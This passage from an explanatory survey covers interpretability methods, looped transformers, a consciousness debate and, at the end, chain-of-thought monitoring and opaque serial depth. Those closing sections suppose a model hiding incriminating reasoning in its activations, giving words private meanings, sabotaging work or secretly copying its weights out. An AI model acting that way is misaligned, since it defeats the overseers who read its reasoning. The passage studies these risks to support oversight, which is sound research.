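This graph describes the substitute network's computation on one prompt. The transcoders copy the original model imperfectly, and the method takes the attention proportions as given, though much of the model's computation may go into setting them. The graph is best treated as a detailed hypothesis, which researchers can test by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

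In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits directly through MLP neurons, without the substitute. They found that these neurons describe the model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. For questions that lead from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small sets of neurons for the intermediate step and could change the answer by changing those neurons.

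### Two ways to add on a clock face

Even a correct description of a circuit may apply only to the network in which researchers found it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock.

Some networks learned what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm, which places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. To add nine and five on a clock face, it adds 270° and 150° to get 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or two o'clock. Other networks learned the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points instead. The midpoint between nine and five lies in the direction 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420° again.

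The two methods differ in how they depend on the gap between the numbers. For points at angles *α* and *β* on a circle of radius one, the midpoint has the coordinates

½(cos *α* + cos *β*) = cos((*α* − *β*)/2) · cos((*α* + *β*)/2)

½(sin *α* + sin *β*) = cos((*α* − *β*)/2) · sin((*α* + *β*)/2)

The shared factor cos((*α* − *β*)/2) shrinks to zero as the two points move to opposite sides of the circle, where their midpoint is the centre and has no direction. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles with the numbers arranged differently on each, and its confidence varies with the gap between the two numbers even if all its answers are right.

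Both kinds of network place numbers on circles, so researchers cannot tell them apart by probing for a circle or by counting correct answers. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in the training settings or the starting weights could determine which algorithm a network learned. Some networks ran several algorithms in parallel. So researchers who establish a mechanism in one model still have to check for it in another, even one with the same architecture and training data.

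### When several explanations fit the same network

Clock and Pizza are different mechanisms in different networks. A more troubling possibility is that one network supports many incompatible explanations, and that the usual tests cannot distinguish among them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways. For example, a circuit can compute "*a* or *b*" and exclude the case "*a* and *b*", or compute "*a* but not *b*" and "*b* but not *a*" and combine them.

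Méloux and colleagues first ran each part of the network that connects inputs to output on its own. They found 85 such circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and they could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons whose activations matched each algorithm's intermediate values under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

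The toy setting inflates these numbers. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases in which rival explanations could predict different outputs. Networks that had to learn up to four gates at once supported fewer explanations. But a larger network does not solve the problem by itself, since the last few layers of one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. Yavuz's non-overlapping groups show a milder version of the problem in language models.

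Finding many circuits with different parts is harmless if they all perform the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that Bayat Makou and colleagues found such equivalent circuits when they varied the inputs for a fixed task. But *Explanation Multiplicity* itself varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test in each case whether two circuits are equivalent.

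Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a more general objection concerning causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Suppose a network must decide whether two pairs of symbols are alike, meaning that the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. For the input A A / B C, only the left pair matches, so the answer is no. A plausible algorithm compares the symbols within each pair and then compares the two results. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, researchers also run it on D D / E E and copy the activations that supposedly hold the right pair's result into the A A / B C run. If the network uses the algorithm, the answer should change to yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such predictions that are correct.

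To find the activations to copy, researchers train a map that separates the algorithm's variables within a layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under a few conditions, an arbitrarily complex map can make *any* algorithm for a task fit any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that every layer preserves all the information in the input and can still lead to every possible output. Such a map can identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's output, and choose new activations that make the remaining layers produce that output. The map, rather than the network, then carries out the algorithm. Adding an intervention therefore does not remove the problem of the overly flexible probe.

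Experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this. Language models learn to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Using a flexible map, the researchers matched an algorithm for this task with 100% accuracy to models whose weights were still random and which could not do the task.

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, which are too simple to carry out an algorithm themselves. In the 410-million-weight model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after the model had learned the task. But this remedy assumes that networks encode concepts linearly, as directions among their activations. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives reason to be cautious about this assumption. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is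 added to the model's activations. If each direction had a single meaning, adding the vector more strongly would only increase the same effect.

Testing predictions on new inputs is a better remedy. The flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names had not appeared in training. Building on this point, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that a network may, in a minimal sense, implement every algorithm that some map can fit to it, but denies that every such algorithm *explains* what the network does. If a child really uses the algorithm above to compare pairs of shapes and faces, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. Likewise, if a model has a general method for checking whether a price lies between two others, the method should work in both Canadian dollars and Turkish lira.

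The objections therefore undermine claims to have found *the* algorithm merely because it fits, but they weaken narrower claims much less. The examiner at the bank can establish that marriage does not affect the score without settling which algorithm the network uses, and many practical questions about AI systems are similarly narrow.

### Why an unsuccessful search proves little

If researchers look for a mechanism in a model and don't find it, the model may lack the mechanism or may have it in a form their method cannot detect.

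A method for finding a learned mechanism may assume the wrong kind of encoding. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol's identity as the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence as the vector's size. A linear method that looks for a separate direction for each position would miss this encoding.

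Redundancy is another cause of false negatives. If two components can each supply a fact, switching off either one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Some attention components also contribute more after researchers disable the ones that normally do the job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that the reverse test, which starts from a corrupted run and restores one component at a time, finds both redundant components. But it fails when two components must work together, because restoring only one does not help.

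The search may also be too weak. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that begins by copying the first symbol, and none of their maps matched it more than about half the time, which is roughly the rate of guessing. But further experiments suggested that the network did retain the first symbol and that their most flexible map was too small to extract it. Yavuz searched all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons, but had chosen those 12 in advance and searched no others.

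A failure to find a mechanism is stronger evidence that it is absent if the same method has found a known mechanism of the same kind, preferably one that researchers deliberately trained into a similar model. Even then, the failure is evidence only against the forms of the mechanism that the method could have detected. A proof that the architecture cannot implement the mechanism is much stronger evidence of absence.

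### Individual neurons in 2026

Work in late 2026 suggests that the basic parts of language models are easier to interpret than most researchers had thought. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles". It estimated that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

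Cammarata argues that researchers mistook the way neurons grow during training for arbitrary mixing. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were unrelated. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job.

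The companion paper uses tests that depend less on such judgements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of each neuron in another Qwen model, then checked whether a second model could use the description to predict when the neuron would fire. It was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text. They also switched off the weakest 92% of the Qwen model's neuron activations on every pass, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They note that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

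*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. One neuron is active in two seemingly unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and promotes the word "John" in both. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

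An explanation built from readable parts can still be long. inneratom-ai repeated the switching-off test on 23 models, with the same 2.9% limit on added error (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026). From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number per token rose about twentyfold. MLP neurons are also only part of a transformer. Linsefors still expects superposition in the vectors that carry information between layers, which would make that part of the computation hard to read (*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026).

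If the findings about neurons hold up, researchers can form hypotheses about mechanisms with much less work, because they can often start from the model's own neurons without first training a sparse autoencoder. The hypotheses still need the same tests. A description of when a neuron fires doesn't show that an answer depends on it. Yavuz's capital-city neurons, for example, looked important until Yavuz tried the right replacement values.

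Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards nearer-term safety work. The team had long aimed to break models down completely into understandable components. When it investigates unwanted behaviour, it often needs to find out which factors in the context drove a model's decision, and an intervention can help to answer that without a full circuit.

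## Recurrence: a loop in the design or a loop in the computation

A system is recurrent by design if engineers have given it a path along which a result returns to an earlier point. People also call a computation recurrent if it repeats one operation to improve a result, and a network can learn to do this without any such path. Consider an old method for finding the square root of a number *a*. Start with a guess *s* and replace it with

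new *s* = ½(*s* + *a*/*s*)

For *a* = 2 and a first guess of 1, three rounds give 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. A programmer can write this formula once and run it three times, or write it out three times, and get the same numbers. A network with three layers might also learn to compute one round in each layer, so that its computation repeats although its design contains no loop.

### Where a loop can run

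In the recurrent networks described earlier, the loop runs along the text, and every token adds another round.

A looped transformer repeats in depth instead, passing each token through the same block of layers several times before it produces an output. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the architectures of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a model with downloadable weights from July 2026. Its 22 layers run twice for every token, which makes 44 layer applications. Sharing the weights saves memory but hardly any computation, and each application needs its own entries in the KV cache. The top of the stack for one token still has no path to the bottom of the stack for the next, except through the token that the system samples. (The Information reported in 2026 that OpenAI's Astra has a looped design, which the company has not confirmed.)

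Any language model that generates one token at a time also has a loop outside its layers, because each token becomes part of the next input. Some designs feed back more than the token. The "full-bandwidth transformer" of August 2026, which Raschka also describes, combines the new token's vector with the final vector computed for the previous token. It therefore carries a hidden state across tokens, although from the outside it looks like a transformer taking its own output as input.

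A network without loops can also learn an iterative algorithm, with later layers repeating what earlier layers did. The number of layers limits how many iterations the network can run, but we can't tell from the design whether it runs any.

| Kind of recurrence | What returns | Number of rounds | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state across tokens | a block of numbers | one per token | the design |
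| Block repeated in depth | each token's vector | set by engineers, or by a learned exit rule | the design |
| Written output as input | the sampled token | one per token written | the design, including the sampling step |
| Learned iteration without a loop | nothing returns | at most the number of layers | the trained weights |

Anyone with the code can check whether a model has a hidden state, a repeated block or a path from output to input. The code doesn't show what the trained model uses them for, if anything.

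### The unfolding argument

The best-known answer to whether a loop itself matters, if it can be written out as a sequence of steps, comes from the study of consciousness. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) criticised theories that identify consciousness with a particular pattern of causes inside a system. One such theory, recurrent processing theory, holds that vision becomes conscious when later areas of the brain send signals back to earlier ones. Another, integrated information theory (IIT), assigns every system a number, Φ, that depends on how its parts constrain one another. Φ is zero for any feedforward system, in which signals travel only forwards, so IIT implies that no such system is conscious.

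The argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which it ties to people's reports of what they experience.
2. For every recurrent system there is a feedforward system with the same input-output function, and the reverse.
3. No experiment can tell two such systems apart unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Scientists cannot assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the brain basis of consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

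Suppose a conscious recurrent system has a feedforward twin that gives the same reports. If the twin is also conscious, any theory that makes recurrence necessary for consciousness is false. If the theory is kept and the twin is counted as unconscious, no experiment could ever support the theory, so Doerig and colleagues conclude that it lies outside science.

There are two ways to defend the second premise, and they are easy to confuse. The first is to write out the loop. If a recurrent network runs for at most *N* rounds, *N* copies of its operation in a row compute the same result and pass through the same intermediate values, as in the square-root example. The second, which Doerig and colleagues use, relies on universal approximation theorems, which state that a large enough feedforward network can approximate any input-output function to any desired accuracy. Such a network need not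 reproduce the intermediate values, since it could approximate square roots by fitting a curve instead of repeatedly improving a guess.

In the reverse direction, Doerig and colleagues raise a feedforward network's Φ without changing its behaviour by inserting a recurrent device with a high Φ and then adding layers that undo the device's effect. They also imagine a surgeon replacing the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the patient still describes the sound of rain in the same words.

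### Replies to the argument

Defenders of IIT reply that the argument assumes functionalism, the view that a mental state depends only on what it does. According to *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog summary of their reply, they accept that the two systems are equivalent in every respect "except for consciousness". They also think it is legitimate to favour a human over an unknown machine based on what we know about the human's internal structure.

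In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer that this means consciousness has no causal effects. If experience can vary while every report stays the same, reports are not evidence of experience. But IIT derives its axioms from what people report about their own experience, so its defenders would have to give up their starting point.

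The fourth premise is more vulnerable. Scientists often calibrate an indirect measure on clear cases and then apply it to unclear ones. Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that a practical stand-in for Φ is low in coma and high in wakefulness, which suggests it could be applied to a patient who cannot speak. They reply that brains are recurrent because recurrence saves neurons and a brain has to fit inside a skull, so high Φ may accompany consciousness in humans without being what consciousness consists in. This is a good reason not to extend the measure to machines, which face other constraints, but it doesn't rule out using internal measurements on people.

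The argument may also apply to the functionalist theories that Doerig and colleagues exempt from it, such as global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when a system makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They sketch a feedforward network that does this by copying the contents of a workspace from each layer to the next, so that other processes can read them at any layer. But another system with the same input-output function might have no workspace. An extreme case would be Block's machine, which looks up its side of every conversation in a table. No behavioural experiment could distinguish the two systems, so anyone who wants to say that only one of them has a workspace must look inside, and must again decide what internal evidence counts.

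### What carries over to AI safety

The second premise matters most for claims about what an AI system can do. "It has no loop, so it cannot do this" is a bad argument if the task has a maximum length and the network can be as large as it needs to be, but a good one once someone shows that the equivalent network would need more layers or neurons than the real one has. Doerig and colleagues grant that feedforward networks usually need many more neurons than recurrent ones. Most practical cases therefore depend on how much larger the network becomes when the loop is unfolded, and the circuit results described earlier are partly an attempt to calculate this.

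The fourth premise doesn't carry over to safety. Researchers who suspect that a model reasons unseen can check their measurements independently by changing an activation and seeing whether the predicted answer changes. Also, two systems that produce the same outputs from the same inputs aren't necessarily equally safe, because one might write every intermediate result where an overseer can read it while the other keeps them all in its activations.

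A real loop, unlike its written-out copy, can also run for more rounds after training. Huginn, the model discussed next, trained with an average of 32 rounds and can run with 64 or more. An ordinary transformer with 132 layers keeps that number unless someone rebuilds it.

### Does Huginn use its loop?

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn to see whether a language model could reason by repeating a block of layers instead of writing more text. It has 3.5 billion weights and only eight distinct layers. Two layers turn the text into a vector *e*, four layers form the loop, and two layers produce the output. Starting from random noise *s*₀, the loop computes

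*sᵢ* = *R*(*e*, *sᵢ*₋₁)

where *R* stands for the four repeated layers. The vector *e* enters again in every round. At 32 rounds, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer applications.

In an early training run that failed, the network ran its loop, but its predictions were equally good with one round and with 32. Geiping and colleagues found that the network had learned to ignore the incoming state *sᵢ*₋₁. They changed the arrangement of the normalisation steps, lowered the learning rate and started again. Anyone judging the failed network by its diagram would have wrongly concluded that it was using 132 layers' worth of sequential computation.

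The final model does use the loop. In the table, ARC-Challenge is a set of science questions on which random guessing would score 25%, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The GSM8K scores come from *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), in which Lu, Yang and colleagues instructed the model to give only its final answer.

| Rounds | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K, answer only |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23.0% | 3.1% |
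| 8 | 32.5% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 34.4% | 4.8% |
| 32 | 38.2% | 4.9% |

Without written reasoning, Huginn scored only 4.6% on GSM8K, even with 256 rounds of the loop. When it could write out its reasoning, it scored 24.9% in the same comparison, even under strict marking. In a test by Geiping and colleagues that allowed written reasoning, it scored zero with one round and 34.8% with 32. The loop and the written text evidently serve different functions, and the model needs both.

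Geiping and colleagues also trained a version without recurrence on the same data. After 180 billion tokens, the looped model scored 9.0% on GSM8K, five times the non-recurrent model's 1.8%. On SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, it scored 80.6% against 73.2%, only about a tenth higher. Looping also multiplies the computation spent on each token, so these results do not show how much of the gain comes from repeating a block rather than from the extra computation.

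None of this shows that the rounds form a chain of reasoning in which one result leads to the next. Lu and colleagues looked for such a chain in sums like 2 × 3 + 1. If Huginn first worked out 6 and then 7, the token "6" should become prominent in the early rounds and "7" later. They decoded the state after each round with the model's output step, as if the model had stopped there. In the 67 suitable sums that Huginn got right, the tokens for the intermediate and final answers rose quickly together, with the final answer generally ahead. A reversal around the sixth round might reflect some re-evaluation.

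The decoding was unreliable. After the last of the four looped layers, direct decoding produced words such as "friendships" and "impulse", but decoding the same state through the model's two final layers produced digits. Lu and colleagues therefore report little evidence of a hidden chain of thought but do not rule one out.

### A state that lasts two rounds

A better decoding method and especially interventions have since given a clearer picture. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) estimated how changes to an intermediate state affect a later state on average, and used this estimate to translate the intermediate state into the later one before decoding. They ran Huginn for 16 rounds. When the prompt asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, they could read "Tokyo" from the second or third round through the last.

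Huginn still seems to need the prompt in later rounds, even though it looks as if it computes an answer early and then holds it in memory. Wang and Reid tested this by removing the vector *e* from the eighth round onwards. The answer's typical rank among all possible tokens was 11 just before the cut. It worsened to 2,749 in the first round without *e* and soon afterwards to about 40,000, which is no better than chance.

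Removing an input that the network has always received could break it, as zeroing the capital-city neurons did in Yavuz's experiment. So Wang and Reid also replaced *e* with the vector from a prompt that differed in one word. The output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, including those where they waited until the twelfth round to make the swap. The old answer faded within about two rounds, and the new one came close to the top within about four.

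They conclude that Huginn keeps recomputing its answer from the prompt and retains its own earlier results for only about two rounds. The design permits a chain of 64 looped layer applications in 16 rounds, but four rounds were enough on these prompts, and the rest mostly repeated the same computation. The prompts were short and mostly factual, so a harder task might make more use of the loop. Even so, the number of layers multiplied by the number of rounds should be used only as an upper limit on how much a looped model reasons unseen.

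### Ouro and the value of a few loops

Ouro, another looped model, repeats its whole stack of layers. Its larger version has 2.6 billion weights in 48 layers, which run four times. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, reports that it was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens and that its two versions match models of up to 12 billion weights. The paper attributes this advantage to using knowledge better rather than to storing more of it.

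The comparison with a 12-billion-weight model is less striking than it sounds. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loop the Loopies!* that looping a model four times roughly quadruples its training computation, so a fair comparison for Ouro is a model with about 4 × 2.6 = 10.4 billion weights. By that standard, Ouro performs about as well as its computation would suggest, but it saves memory. A fair comparison for Huginn would be a model with 112 billion weights.

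Ouro was trained to predict correctly at the end of every loop, whereas Huginn was trained only on its final output, and this difference affected how the two models work. Wang and Reid gave Ouro the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In the first loop they could read only words such as "boots" and "footwear". "Italy", which is not in the prompt, appeared in the second loop and remained in the third and fourth. However, the internal representation of Italy did not persist from one loop to the next. At the end of each loop the network converted its results into a form close to output tokens, and the next loop rebuilt the representation. An intervention therefore had to be maintained through all the remaining loops, because otherwise the network tended to restore the original content.

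The fourth and last loop left the prediction unchanged for 92% of tokens. Harder tasks took more loops. Ouro predicted "Paris" after one loop when asked about the Eiffel Tower's country, but needed all four to settle on an answer to 47 + 38. Ouro also has a trained exit gate that can choose an earlier loop's output. Raschka notes that the published software computes all four loops before the gate chooses, so a component that appears to save computation may not do so when the system runs.

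More loops help less and less in general. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) trained models with four layers, looped up to 12 times, and fitted their accuracy with

accuracy = *α* log(*D*) + *β*

where *D* is the number of layer applications. On this formula, going from 4 to 8 applications improves accuracy as much as going from 24 to 48. On simple reasoning tasks, a given increase in depth through looping helped 1.19 times as much as the same increase through new layers.

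### Loopie: a loop that saves time

The loop in Loopie, a model from July 2026, serves mainly to make training more efficient. The larger version has 20 billion weights, of which about 2 billion are active for any token, and runs each layer twice. Loopie repeats each layer immediately, in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, whereas Huginn and Ouro finish a whole block before repeating it, in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Gao and colleagues found that Loopie's order did slightly worse than the block order early in training and better after about 1.2 trillion tokens.

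They report that Loopie substantially outperforms an ordinary 30-billion-weight model trained with the same "compute budget". By this they mean the same training time on the same hardware. Loopie actually performs about 42% more computation in its layers by their estimate:

(27 × 2 × 2304²) / (48 × 2048²) ≈ 1.42

Here, Loopie has 27 stored layers, 2 loops and vectors of width 2304, while the ordinary model has 48 stored layers and vectors of width 2048. Loopie can do more in the same time because storing fewer layers frees memory, which lets each processor handle twice as many examples at once. This is an engineering advantage, but it doesn't show that loops make a model better at reasoning for the same number of operations.

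Loopie runs 27 × 2 = 54 layer applications per token, against 48 in the ordinary model. The word "recurrent" applies only to Loopie, yet the longest chain of computation within a forward pass is nearly the same length in both. An overseer who worries about unseen reasoning has little reason to treat them differently on that ground. The overseer has more reason to treat Huginn differently when it runs 32 rounds, so the loop count is more informative than the label "recurrent".

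### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A loop may also have most of its effect during training. In June 2025 the Singapore laboratory Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, a brain-inspired network with 27 million weights. It has two recurrent modules, a slow "planner" called H and a fast "worker" called L. An outer loop feeds the model's output back in for refinement. Sapient reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

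ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, measured HRM's score at 32% on its hidden puzzles, then removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that an ordinary transformer of the same size, used in place of the planner and worker modules, scored within about five percentage points of HRM. With a single outer loop, the two systems performed equally well. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the remaining gap. The planner and worker, the most publicised part of the design, therefore contributed little.

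The outer loop contributed much more. Allowing one round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and eight loops doubled it. ARC Prize then varied the number of loops separately in training and at test time. Models trained with up to 16 loops scored more than 15 points higher than models trained with one, even when both ran only once on the test puzzles. Adding loops at test time helped much less. The loop had mainly helped training find better weights, much as search helped shape the weights of Leela's network. Disabling the loop in the finished model would therefore leave much of its benefit in place.

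Most of the performance came from learning the particular test puzzles. To answer a puzzle, HRM received one grid and an identification number, but not the puzzle's examples. It had learned during training which rule went with which number. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on the examples from the 400 evaluation puzzles, it still reached 31%.

A later model supports the sceptical reading of the two modules. The Tiny Recursive Model replaced them with a single small network of about 7 million weights that repeatedly refines its answer, and ARC Prize reports a score of about 45%. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examined the published version and found that voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle accounted for 10.75 points of the score. It also found that the model solved no puzzles when their identification numbers were replaced with blank or random ones, however many times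 it looped.

### Consciousness as the hard case

In all these experiments, researchers could check an idea about the loop against the model's answers. They can't check claims about consciousness this way, especially in language models, which learned to talk about feelings by imitating people who have them.

In 2023, Butlin, Long and colleagues proposed a method for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, which they developed further in 2025. They take several theories of consciousness and derive from each a list of "indicators", features that a conscious system should have if the theory is right. The more indicators an AI system has, the stronger the case that it is conscious, though no indicator is proof. They assume computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. One indicator, derived from recurrent processing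 theory, requires "algorithmic recurrence", which is a property of the computation rather than of the chip's wiring.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, extend this approach to theories that reject functionalism. They list "recursivity" twice, once as a property of the algorithm and once as feedback between physical parts. They judge the processing of present language models to be "fundamentally feedforward". In their account, the model resets completely after each forward pass and keeps only the text it has written.

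A language model does keep a KV cache. The cache adds no information, since the system could delete it and recompute it from the text, but the same is true of a recurrent network's hidden state. The difference is that a recurrent network can keep developing a result at every token without writing anything down.

Chandaria and colleagues themselves warn that a system's functional organisation "cannot simply be read off its feedforward form". Their main evidence is work by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who found a small set of internal representations in language models that behaves somewhat like a global workspace. The model can put these representations into words and use them in many later computations, but it can hold only a few at a time. A standard transformer does all this in one forward pass, with the sequence of layers taking the place of time. Some researchers prefer to call this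 a working memory. Wang and Reid found similar representations in the looped models Ouro and Huginn, so a loop in the design seems neither to create nor to prevent them.

Whether any of this matters for consciousness depends on which kind of loop a theory requires, and several theories have more than one reading.

| Theory and reading | What it requires | Loop in the software | Learned iteration without a loop |
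|---|---|---|---|
| IIT | physical parts that constrain one another | not enough | not enough |
| Recurrent processing, physical | feedback between physical parts | not enough | not enough |
| Recurrent processing, computational | repeated processing of the same content | enough | enough, if it carries out the same steps |
| Global workspace, physical | self-sustaining mutual activation | not enough | not enough |
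| Global workspace, computational | making information widely available | enough only if it does this | enough only if it does this |

The fourth row down from IIT, like the second, relies on a reading that Chandaria and colleagues describe but do not endorse. On this computational reading of recurrent processing theory, a deep enough feedforward network that mimics a recurrent one should count as its equal, because it runs the same algorithm. The absence of a loop in the diagram therefore cannot settle whether a network meets the computational indicator. Researchers would have to check whether the layers carry out repeated steps, since a network that only approximates the same outputs would not qualify.

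IIT applies to the physical hardware rather than the network diagram. Ordinary processors fetch numbers from memory, combine them and put them back on a fixed schedule, whether the program describes a looped transformer or an ordinary one. Huginn's loop therefore gives it no advantage under IIT. The result might differ if the same network ran on neuromorphic hardware, where physical units both store and process information and act on one another directly.

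Functionalists find it hard to believe that moving a program to another chip could create or abolish experience without changing a word the system produces. The feedforward implant for hearing illustrates their point, since neither the patient nor the rest of the brain could detect the difference. IIT's defenders reasonably reply that an algorithm leaves out most of what physically happens, just as even an accurate simulation of a fire produces no flames, and that nobody has shown the omitted part to be irrelevant to experience.

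Chandaria and colleagues built a statistical model that combines a person's confidence in each kind of theory with the evidence for its indicators. Its probabilities that present language models are conscious range from below 1% to about 80%, depending on the assumptions. The researchers stress that this range shows how sensitive the result is to those assumptions and is not an estimate. More interpretability research could change the answer for someone who accepts a computational theory, but it would change almost nothing for a convinced supporter of IIT, who would want to see the chip's circuit diagram.

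## How much unseen reasoning a design allows

The number of loops in a design is only a rough guide to how much a model could work out before it writes anything down. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Redwood Research have each proposed a way to calculate a limit. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, wants AI companies to share such figures. Both groups start from an argument about ordinary transformers.

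### Why long reasoning has to be written down

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought may show an overseer what a model is doing. The first is that models tend to write out reasoning they could have done silently, though further training could remove this habit. The second is that models cannot finish hard enough tasks without writing out some of their reasoning. A transformer can return a result to its lower layers only through a sampled token, so any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text. People can understand that text by default because the model learned to use words from human writing.

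Anyone can check the first part by reading the code. The second part depends on training, and Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could give its words private meanings. The argument matters for safety only if the worst harms require long reasoning. They think sabotage probably does, as does a model secretly copying its own weights to an outside computer, but they leave the question open.

Even if both parts hold, they show only that *some* of the reasoning appears in the text. The written reasoning could look harmless while the incriminating reasoning stays in the activations. The more a model can do in each forward pass, the fewer tasks will force it to write out its reasoning. Defining a "sufficiently long" series of steps requires a way to measure the length of a computation.

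### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is not precise enough. It is unclear whether a normalisation step is a layer of its own, or whether an attention layer should count for more than a simple one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use circuit depth, the measure behind the impossibility results for transformers. They describe the network as a circuit without loops, in which each wire carries a number and each gate does one of two things:

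- combine two numbers by an associative operation, such as adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger
- apply a function to a single number, such as max(0, *x*), provided the function consists of smooth ("analytic") pieces

Each gate counts as one step, and all numbers have the same fixed precision. Adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. The depth of a network that computes the function *f* and has *S* weights is

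Depth(*f*) = the minimum, over all circuits that compute *f* with a number of gates polynomial in *S*, of the longest path through the circuit

Using the minimum avoids counting the extra steps in a wasteful implementation of a function. The size limit excludes giant lookup tables, which would make almost any function look shallow.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through the example of a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies max(0, *x*) to the result. The output neuron computes only the weighted sum.

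| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | max(0, *x*) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (one input) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The four neurons in a layer compute in parallel, so a wider layer adds steps only by making the sums in the next layer longer. The depth could be less than nine, since another circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps. Finding the shortest circuit is intractable in general, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound.

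Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a language model's many forward passes as one large circuit, in which each sampled token feeds into later passes. The next step is to mark the nodes that people can read. These always include the prompt and the final output and, in an ordinary language model, every token of the chain of thought. A search then runs backwards from each readable node and stops wherever it meets another. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth found this way. A transformer that writes a thousand tokens runs a thousand passes in a row, but its opaque serial depth is that of a single pass.

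### Bounds for real models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds by hand for the Gemma 3 family of open models, at the longest text each can take.

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

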